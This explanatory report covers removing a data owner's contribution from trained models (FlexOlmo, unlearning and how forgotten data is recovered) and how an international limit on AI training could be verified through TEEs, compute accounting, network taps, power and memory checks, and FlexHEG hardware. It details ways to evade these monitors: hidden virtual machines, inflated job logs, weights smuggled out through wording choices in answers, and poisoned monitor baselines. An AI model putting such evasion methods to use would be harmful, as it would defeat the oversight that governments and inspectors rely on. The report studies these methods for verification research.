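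Phone users can opt out but cannot negotiate the terms. Google writes the policy, the software that checks it and the program that uses the data. The hospital has more bargaining power because the developer needs its records. The hospital could write the policy itself, specify the exact program and the value of ε, and run the key service on machines that the developer does not control. It would also need someone able to read the program, and would have to turn down any developer that wanted to keep important parts of the program secret.

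## Withdrawing data after training: FlexOlmo

An access policy like Google's can stop a developer from starting new training on the hospital's records, but neither the policy nor deletion of the records changes a model already trained on them. The developer also cannot simply subtract the hospital's contribution from the weights, because each training step starts from the weights that earlier steps produced.

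Subtracting the change a record made to a model's weights doesn't remove its full effect, because the record also changed how far later records moved them. Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0, and each record moves it halfway towards the record's own value. Records of 4, 8 and 2 take the weight to 2, then 5, then 3.5. The first record moved it by 2, so subtracting that would leave 1.5, but training on only the other two records takes the weight to 4 and then 3. In a large model, this happens across billions of weights.

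In July 2025, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released FlexOlmo, a language model that keeps each data owner's contribution in a separate part that the host can leave out.

### Three ways to remove data

Exact retraining means training the model again without the withdrawn records. The new model has learned nothing from those records, so researchers use it as the standard for judging other methods. *Forget the Data, Keep the Capability* (2026) does this for image search. Exact retraining is expensive. Training FlexOlmo's base model took three days on 512 H100 GPUs, and a developer might have to retrain again a week later if another owner withdrew data.

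Approximate machine unlearning adjusts the existing weights so that the model behaves as if it had never seen the data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes the goal as removing the influence of the "forget data" while preserving performance on the "retain data". Unlearning usually takes far less compute than retraining, but someone then has to verify that the influence is gone.

Separation by design means deciding before training which weights each dataset may change. Withdrawing a dataset then means deleting the weights it was allowed to change. FlexOlmo works this way, so it cannot withdraw data from a model that a developer has already trained on everyone's data together.

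### How FlexOlmo combines separately trained experts

Each layer of a Transformer has an attention part, which relates tokens to one another, and a feedforward network, which processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model has several feedforward networks in each layer, called experts, and a small router that chooses which experts process each token. Developers normally train the experts and the router together on pooled data. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes how to train the experts separately.

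1. Ai2 trains a 7-billion-parameter model on public web text.
2. Each data owner downloads this model and gives every layer two experts, both copies of the public one. The owner freezes one copy and all the attention weights, and trains only the other copy on its own data.
3. The owner also trains a router row, a list of numbers that represents its kind of text. The row starts as an average of numerical summaries of sample documents.
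4. The owner sends the host its trained expert and router row, but no data.
5. The host puts all the experts into one model and stacks their router rows. It does not need to train them together.
6. For each token, the router scores every expert by comparing its row with the token's internal values. The layer uses the four highest-scoring experts and adds up their outputs, giving more weight to higher scores.

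To leave out an owner's data, the host deletes that owner's expert and router row.

Experts from different owners are compatible, despite never being trained together, because each is trained alongside the same frozen public expert. When Shi and colleagues skipped this step in a smaller test, the average score fell from 46.7 to 38.8, and the maths score from 51.5 to 19.3.

### Datasets and scores

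The full model has the public expert and seven others, each trained on one type of data: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, maths or Reddit posts. These seven datasets range from 10 billion to 202 billion tokens, and each of the seven training runs used 50 billion tokens. The datasets stand in for private data, but Ai2 held all of them, so the experiment did not involve separate owners with data to keep secret.

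| Model | Average with four datasets, 24 tasks | Average with eight datasets, 31 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Public data only | 36.9 | 42.4 |
| Best earlier method of merging models | 43.4 | 47.6 |
| FlexOlmo, no joint training | 46.7 | 51.3 |
| FlexOlmo, router tuned afterwards | 47.8 | 52.4 |
| Conventional mixture of experts, all data pooled | 51.5 | Not reported |

The pooled model used about twice as much computation as FlexOlmo. A pooled model trained with the same computation as FlexOlmo, and therefore half the data, scored 46.3. Keeping the data separate seems to lower the score by a few points at most.

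The paper's headline figure is a 41% relative improvement over the public model, but the averages in the table rose by only 30% and 24%. Much of the gain came from subjects the public model did badly on, such as maths, where the score rose from 8.2 to 48.5 in the full test. Shi and colleagues did each training run only once because of the cost, so small differences may be due to chance. The combined model also takes more compute to run, since it uses 20 billion of its 37 billion weights for each token, compared with 7 billion for the public model.

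Leaving out the news expert lowered the score for news writing and had little effect on unrelated tasks. The public model alone had scored 76.0 on news writing, compared with 80.7 for the full FlexOlmo. Withdrawing an owner's data therefore removes what that data added, but not what the model learned about the subject from other sources.

### Three owners, one of whom withdraws

Suppose the hospital, a clinic and a medical publisher each contribute an expert. To keep the arithmetic simple, each expert outputs a single number, and the layer uses all four experts.

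| Expert | Output | Weight before | Weight after the hospital withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 2 | 30% | 50% |
| Hospital | 7 | 40% | Deleted |
| Clinic | 4 | 15% | 25% |
| Publisher | 6 | 15% | 25% |

Before the withdrawal, the layer outputs 0.6 + 2.8 + 0.6 + 0.9 = 4.9. Afterwards, the router divides the hospital's 40% among the other experts in proportion to their weights, and the output is 1 + 1 + 1.5 = 3.5. The layer would have produced the same output if the hospital had never joined. The other experts do not change, because their owners trained them without the hospital's records or its expert.

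Router tuning, an optional step, can make the removal inexact. Each owner picks public documents that resemble its private ones, and the host uses them to adjust all the router rows together. The clinic's row may then carry a slight trace of the hospital's data even after the hospital's expert is removed. The host could go back to the untuned rows, which scored about one point lower in the tests, or tune them again without the documents the hospital picked. The hospital's data may also remain in the model if another owner had a copy of the same records, or if some of them were on the public web.

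Deleting the expert changes only the host's own model. Ai2 has put FlexOlmo's weights online, and if the hospital's expert were among them, anyone who had downloaded it could keep using it. A model distilled from FlexOlmo's answers would also keep whatever it had learned from the hospital's expert, mixed into its ordinary weights. The hospital could limit the use of downloaded copies by giving its expert to only one host, or by encrypting it under a policy like the Weight Custody Manifest's.

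### Checking that the host has removed the expert

Ai2's *Introducing FlexOlmo* (2025) promises that contributors can deactivate their data at any time. But the host is the one who removes the module trained on that data, and it has a reason not to, because the module improves its product. Shi and colleagues write that removing a module "guarantees complete removal" of its data, but the conference version of their paper states that it contains no formal results. The guarantee comes from how the model is built and assumes that the host has deleted the module.

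If the host served the model from a TEE, attestation could report the hash of every expert in use, and the hospital could check that its own was missing. Because the experts are separate, the remaining ones should still have the hashes their owners recorded when they contributed them, so nobody has to judge from the model's behaviour whether the hospital's data has been removed. However, the attestation would cover only that server, and the host could run the old version on another.

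Without attestation, the hospital could ask the model questions that its expert used to answer especially well. Good answers would be only weak evidence of cheating, because the publisher's expert might know the same facts.

### What an expert reveals about its data

An owner that sends an expert instead of its records still reveals something about those records. Shi and colleagues took 10,000 documents from the maths dataset, prompted the model with the first 32 tokens of each, and generated ten 256-token continuations per document. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original.

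| Model | Documents extracted |
|---|---|
| Public model, which had not trained on the maths data | 0.1% |
| FlexOlmo with the maths expert | 0.7% |
| Maths expert alone | 1.6% |
| Test model trained 100 times on a small dataset | 60% |

Ai2's announcement cites the 0.7%, but 1.6% is more relevant to an owner who distrusts the host, because the host has the expert's file and can run it alone. According to Shi and colleagues' data table, the Reddit dataset was half the size of the maths dataset, so with the same 50 billion tokens of training, its expert would have gone through the data about five times. Shi and colleagues nevertheless consider their figures a likely upper limit, on the grounds that maths was the smallest dataset and its expert went through the data three times.

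The test also detects only near-verbatim text. *Characterizing Recoverable Expert-Utilization Signatures in Fine-Tuned Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) reports that the pattern of which experts a model uses can be a fingerprint of its training data, and that an attacker can recover this pattern through ordinary queries. Shi and colleagues recommend that owners of sensitive data train their experts with differential privacy, but they did not test this.

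### Small datasets and individual patients

FlexOlmo suits owners with a great deal of text. If the hospital has 100,000 patients with 5,000 tokens each, a 50-billion-token training run would go through its 500 million tokens 100 times. The test model that leaked 60% of its documents was trained for the same number of passes. To reduce the risk of a similar leak, the hospital would have to train for much less time, and might then gain little from an expert with roughly 4 billion weights.

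Smaller experts may help. *FlexMoRE* (Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) replaced six of FlexOlmo's experts with low-rank adapters, each of which stores a compressed version of the difference between an owner's expert and the public one. The average score rose from 45.46 to 47.18, while the model shrank from 33.27 billion weights to 10.75 billion. The best adapter size ranged from rank 16 for creative writing to rank 2,048 for maths. These scores are somewhat optimistic because Pirchert and colleagues chose the ranks using the same groups of tests. They also compressed experts that Ai2 had already trained on billions of tokens, so it is unclear how well an adapter would learn from a small dataset.

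Neither system can remove one patient from an expert. The hospital would have to retrain its expert without that patient's records, though the other owners would not have to do anything. Retraining on 50 billion tokens would take about 1,800 GPU-hours at the speed of Ai2's original training. The hospital could collect removal requests and retrain every few months, or divide its patients among several small adapters and retrain only the one affected. Giving every patient a separate adapter would be impractical. *MLUBench* (2026), which tests a system that uses adapters for unlearning, describes handling a million requests as an open problem.

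### How reliable unlearning is

The only alternative to retraining a model trained on pooled data is approximate unlearning, and recent tests give little reason to rely on it. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, researchers have repeatedly recovered supposedly forgotten information by rephrasing a question or translating it into another language. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that quantization, which stores weights with fewer digits to save memory, can unintentionally restore the information. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 3.1 to 3.3, rounding to a whole number gives 3 either way. The paper's own attack recovers private information from the scores the model gives to possible next tokens, without any further training.

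A model can also infer a removed fact from others it retains. For example, it could infer that a patient has diabetes from the fact that the patient takes insulin. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, therefore remove supporting facts as well, which gives more thorough forgetting in their tests. To do this, the hospital would have to find every fact that could reveal a diagnosis.

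Some methods only suppress the information. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) keeps the original weights fixed and uses a small adapter for the unlearning, so removing the adapter restores the original model. That might be acceptable on a server the developer controls, but not for weights that anyone can download.

Recovery tests can also exaggerate what a model has kept. *Representational Inertia* (2026) recovered forgotten knowledge by inserting internal values from the original model into the unlearned one, so the knowledge may have come from those values. A separate check that used only the unlearned model still recovered part of it. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) lists guaranteeing that a model has forgotten something among the field's unsolved problems.

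### Modular models since FlexOlmo

To remove an owner's data cleanly, FlexOlmo has to freeze everything that owners share. Freezing works less well in the later stages of training, when a model learns to follow instructions, use tools and reason. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) found that an expert for using software tools scored 20.3 with the shared layers frozen and 46.4 when some of those layers could change. The paper's system, BAR, lets experts change more of the shared weights at each stage, then averages the different versions. It scored 49.1 overall, close to the 50.5 for retraining on everything.

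BAR is designed to let developers upgrade one skill at a time, and withdrawing data from it would be harder. Suppose three owners' training leaves a shared weight at 2, 4 and 9, so the combined model uses the average, 5. If the third owner withdraws and the host deletes only that owner's expert, the weight stays at 5, although the other two values average 3. The host would need to have kept every owner's version of the shared weights to recalculate the averages. It would also have to retrain the router, which BAR trains on samples from all the owners' data.

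*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) lets experts specialise by themselves during joint training. Keeping only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject lowered performance by about one percentage point, compared with ten for a standard model. But EMO's groups of experts correspond to subjects such as maths or health, and every owner's data can affect all of these groups and the shared layers. Deleting the health experts would remove much of the model's medical ability without guaranteeing that the hospital's data had gone.

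Developers can also use separation to control dangerous knowledge. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moves hazardous knowledge into removable experts, so a developer can give authorised users the full model and release a version without those experts to the public. After deleting the experts, it still used a light round of unlearning to remove as much hazardous knowledge as the strongest unlearning methods do, which suggests that some of the knowledge remained in the rest of the model.

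## Verifying a limit on training across a data centre

FlexOlmo and the systems before it each deal with one model, one dataset or one training run. An international limit on AI training would have to cover everything a country's chips do, including training that a company or government wants to keep secret.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requiring approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would be strict enough to rule out a training run like that of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Companies could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development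 of AI far more capable than people. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

If governments did sign an agreement to limit training, each would want proof that the others' chips ran only permitted work, but would not want foreign inspectors to read its own companies' model weights or its citizens' conversations.

### Accurate, policy-compliant and complete declarations

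In June 2026 Gloria Z examined whether TEEs could provide this proof, in an analysis written during a MIRI fellowship that does not necessarily reflect MIRI's views. The analysis starts with declarations. Suppose a company declares that a data centre with 10,000 GPUs only answers users' questions, using a few approved models. It logs every job, with hashes in place of the model, the input and the output. An inspector then has to establish that the log is

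- accurate, so that each entry names the model that really ran and does not overstate the computing it needed
- policy-compliant, so that every job used an approved model with its safety filters switched on
- complete, so that no work is missing from the log, whether it ran on declared chips or on chips the inspector has never heard of.

TEEs could help a great deal with accuracy and policy compliance. Each server would attest that it runs a program that loads only approved models, applies the filters and writes the log. The inspector would review that program once and check signatures afterwards, without seeing anyone's questions. Companies already sell private AI services built this way, so Gloria Z expects commercial demand to pay for much of the necessary technology.

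Completeness is much harder to verify, because an attestation describes only one virtual machine. The hypervisor, the software that divides a server into virtual machines, can start a second one that trains a forbidden model. The TEE isolates the two machines from each other, so the first one's attestation remains valid and contains no trace of the second. The inspector cannot demand an attestation from a machine they don't know exists. Proof that the first machine controlled all the server's GPUs all day would help, but on the shared B300 servers that Yin and Wang examined, no attestation covered the software that assigns GPUs.

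### What a hidden one per cent could do

Gloria Z estimates how much a small gap matters. If each of the 10,000 GPUs performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, the data centre performs 10¹⁹, and a hidden 1% performs 10¹⁷. The hidden share would reach the ban's threshold in

10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days.

The analysis rounds this to 100 days. In practice, GPUs train models at less than their top speed, and at 40% of that speed the run would take about 290 days. A run at the 10²² threshold, above which approval is needed, would take just over a day at full speed.

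To rule out a forbidden training run over ten years, an inspector would have to keep the hidden share of GPUs below about 0.03%, or three in 10,000. The tolerable percentage shrinks as data centres grow. In a data centre with 100,000 GPUs, a hidden 1% could complete the run in 12 days.

### Accounting for chip time

Compute accounting compares the work in the log with the work the chips could have done. The 10,000 GPUs provide 240,000 GPU-hours a day. If the log accounts for 237,600, the inspector can ask what happened to the other 2,400.

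A dishonest company would make the log add up by overstating the length of every job by 1%. To catch this, the inspector could have randomly chosen jobs run again, much as an auditor repeats segments of a training run. Gloria Z suggests doing this inside a TEE to keep the model and data private. The rerun would reveal a false output or a job that took far less time than the company claimed. A 1% exaggeration would be hard to spot, because honest timings vary by about as much. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites evidence that temperature alone changes training speed by 1 to 2% over a day.

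Random reruns also cannot catch a job that the company left out of the log. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes sampling the data centre's network traffic. Devices on every cable to the outside world would hash all the data passing through and send the hashes to the inspector. The inspector would later choose some hashes, and the company would have to produce the matching data and show which declared jobs it came from. If the company had misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

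Optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre, would give the company and the inspector each a copy of what the other's equipment sent, so they would not need a chip that both trusted. The company could use its copy to confirm that only hashes reached the inspector.

The taps would detect only an attempt to send out the results of hidden training, not the training itself. A company could still smuggle out a model's weights by encoding them in small choices of wording in ordinary answers. Rerunning the answers would expose most of this, but rounding differences between runs would still allow about 0.1 hidden bits per token. At that rate, a full data centre of 200,000 GPUs could send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. That is a worst case, and software that gives exactly repeatable answers could largely prevent it.

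Cankaya and colleagues have simulated the device in software but have not built it. The simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, whereas a single typical data-centre link carries 100 billion. They point to existing network equipment that runs at such speeds. Someone would also have to guard the building against hidden radio links.

### What a power meter can rule out

Every operation uses energy, and an inspector can meter a power cable where the company's software cannot alter the reading. Kimpson, Baker and Graham found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) that total energy only loosely limits how much hidden work is possible, because the energy per operation varies.

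On an A100 GPU, a 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending mostly on the numbers involved. A company could run its declared work on numbers that need little energy and use the energy saved for hidden work. If the declared work took up 42% of the GPU's time, the company could run hidden 8-bit work in the other 58%. Because 8-bit operations run twice as fast as 16-bit ones, the hidden work could amount to 1.16 times the GPU's 16-bit capacity. An inspector could not rule this out from a meter reading, even knowing the declared number format.

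This figure is a theoretical upper limit that includes hidden operations on zeros, which compute nothing useful. In a test, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of capacity without using more total energy than an honest run.

Rerunning the declared work on similar GPUs would lower the limit from 1.16 to 0.34, but the inspector would also have to know the clock speed of the company's GPUs, and nobody has a deployable way to measure it independently. If the hidden work also had to resemble real language-model calculations, and the GPU had been busy throughout, the limit would fall to 0.059. Even this would be too loose for a treaty, because if the same fraction applied to the 10,000 GPUs in Gloria Z's example, the hidden work could reach 10²⁴ operations in about 20 days.

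### Recognising training by its rhythm

The pattern of power use may reveal more than the total. Large training runs alternate between calculating and exchanging results, often about once a second, while a model answering questions has no such regular cycle.

Researchers have looked for this difference at three distances from the chip. Rahman and Tajdari used readings that GPUs already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use (*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, 2026). Kimpson clamped a current probe to a GPU's power cable (*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, 2026). Kimpson and colleagues simulated a single meter for a whole data centre.

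| Measurement | Tested on | Undisguised work | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in GPU readings | Nine GPU models, up to eight GPUs in a server | 98.2% accuracy overall, including disguised work | 43 to 87% accuracy on the hardest cases |
| Current probe | One H200 GPU and a model with 168 million parameters | Flagged all five-second recordings of training | Flagged at least 99.9% of recordings |
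| Data-centre meter | Simulated data only | Detected at least 96% of training runs | Caught at least 87% of runs within a day |

The built-in readings suit a cloud company that wants to know what its customers are doing. A company that owns the chips could falsify the readings, so an international inspector would need tamper-resistant hardware to protect them.

In Kimpson's method, the software learns only what permitted work looks like and flags anything else, so the inspector does not have to anticipate every way of disguising training. However, the inspector has to record the permitted work on the company's own chips, and the company could secretly train a model during the recording. Adding 18 short recordings of training to 340 of permitted work made the software miss one kind of hidden training completely, without raising any other alarm. The inspector would therefore have to supervise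 the recordings and regularly test the software with known examples of training.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate, but if that rate held, 10,000 monitored GPUs would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour.

The data-centre meter would be simpler to install. To evade it, a company would have to greatly vary the amount of work in each training step. In small experiments, this took 93 to 267% more computation to train an equally good model, so a meter could make cheating less efficient even when it failed to detect it. But the simulation tested for a training run that accounted for 90% of the AI equipment's peak power. It treated smaller training jobs as normal background, so the results are no evidence that a meter would find a hidden 1%.

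### Checking what is in memory

A hidden training run also needs memory for its weights. In a memory check, the inspector asks for a hash of data that should be in a GPU's memory and sets a deadline too short for fetching the data from elsewhere. For example, a GPU that reads its own memory at 3,000 gigabytes a second can read 30 gigabytes in 10 milliseconds. Fetching the same amount over a link of 50 gigabytes a second would take 600 milliseconds. If the approved model and random filler had to occupy nearly all the memory, little room would remain for a second model.

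Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) developed a check of this kind in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, along with timed calculations that show whether a GPU is busy with something else. Neither method relies on the GPU's firmware or its maker's keys. The researchers describe the results as heuristic indicators rather than proofs. Some of the timed calculations use a lot of power, and a company that could predict when the checks would run might pause its hidden work during each one.

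Gloria Z argues that a combination of methods would be harder to defeat, because the company would have to falsify the log, power readings, traffic and memory checks consistently. This is plausible, but the studies above tested their methods separately. Some of the measurements could also weaken privacy, since attackers have used a processor's performance counters to extract secrets from TEEs.

### Chips that nobody declared

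Even a perfect log of one data centre would not reveal a second one hidden in a warehouse. The MIRI draft would ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 GPUs outside monitored sites. A cluster of that size would take two years at full speed to perform 10²⁴ operations, but a developer could connect hundreds of such clusters over the internet.

Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that such a cluster would use about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes, and would run day and night. Few businesses use electricity so steadily, so a cluster with its own meter would stand out. Utilities have found similar loads before. In British Columbia, where cannabis growers were stealing electricity, the utility cut the theft by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that each growing site used 20 to 40 kilowatts.

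A cluster that drew its power through a large factory's meter would be much harder to find, and inspectors would have to visit possible hosts. Parshall estimates that in many scenarios this would take about as many visits as the roughly 30,000 inspections the US workplace safety agency carries out each year. The estimate does not cover clusters with their own generators.

### FlexHEG: a secure processor beside each accelerator

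Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would build the inspection into the hardware. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, an August 2024 memo, set out the idea. A small guarantee processor would sit beside each accelerator (the GPU or similar chip that does the AI calculations) and monitor its use. A tamper-evident casing would protect both. According to the *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024), the design would be fully open source and should resist tampering even by states.

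For a training limit, the system might work like this.

1. The governments agree on a rule, for instance that an accelerator may run approved models freely but needs a licence to take part in a large training run.
2. They publish the rule as a program, and each government signs it.
3. The guarantee processor installs the program only if it has enough valid signatures.
4. It counts the accelerator's operations and blocks work that the rule forbids.
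5. It sends inspectors a signed summary that contains no weights or user data.

The guarantee processor monitors the whole accelerator, so its count would include any work done in a second virtual machine. But a large training run uses thousands of accelerators, so their guarantee processors would have to combine their counts or restrict which chips could work together.

The number of signatures required determines who controls the chips. If any four of five governments can change a rule, no single government can block a change, but two together can. If the United States and China must both sign, each has a veto, and a dispute between them could leave a faulty rule in place for years.

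*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) argues that the technology's most distinctive advantages are in international governance. A government could accept a limit knowing that its rivals' chips enforced the same one, and inspectors would not need to see anyone's models. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* suggests commercial benefits too. Data centres could prove to customers that nobody had altered their workloads, and countries could export chips more freely if they could control how buyers used them.

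### Objections to FlexHEG

New chips take years to design and manufacture, and the accelerators already in use have no guarantee processor. A firmware update could add some monitoring to existing chips, but not a tamper-evident casing. Scher and colleagues would therefore begin with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips, and introduce tamper-resistant mechanisms later.

Development is at an early stage. Cankaya and colleagues mention that the company TamperSec is working on tamper-proof enclosures, which would be one of the necessary parts. Governments have been involved mostly in research. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned Aarne and Petrie's study, and IFP wants a publicly funded programme to develop the hardware. From October 2023 to January 2025, the United States required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, as Rahman and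 Tajdari note, but that rule relied on the developers' own reports.

Another difficulty is that Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American. Gloria Z thinks a treaty probably could not rely only on chip makers from one country. China might reasonably fear that the US government could obtain the keys or order a manufacturer to build in a hidden flaw, which a software update could not repair after the chip is sold. An open design would reassure Chinese engineers only if they could also check the finished chips. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey that found that no single way of checking a chip's design and manufacture is enough against a highly capable adversary.

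Whoever controlled the rules could also use the same mechanism to disable a rival country's chips, or to block models that helped people criticise their government. Requiring several signatures protects against one rogue government, but not against collusion among those that hold the keys. In the MIRI draft, the council that governs the agreement would start with only two members, the United States and China. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, which they consider smaller than the risk on the current path.

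Other countries would need some way to oversee the council, which is an international version of Bluemke and colleagues' recursive oversight problem. They could demand their own signing keys before buying the chips. They could also insist on permanent hardware limits that let a rule count operations but never copy a user's data, no matter who signed the rule.
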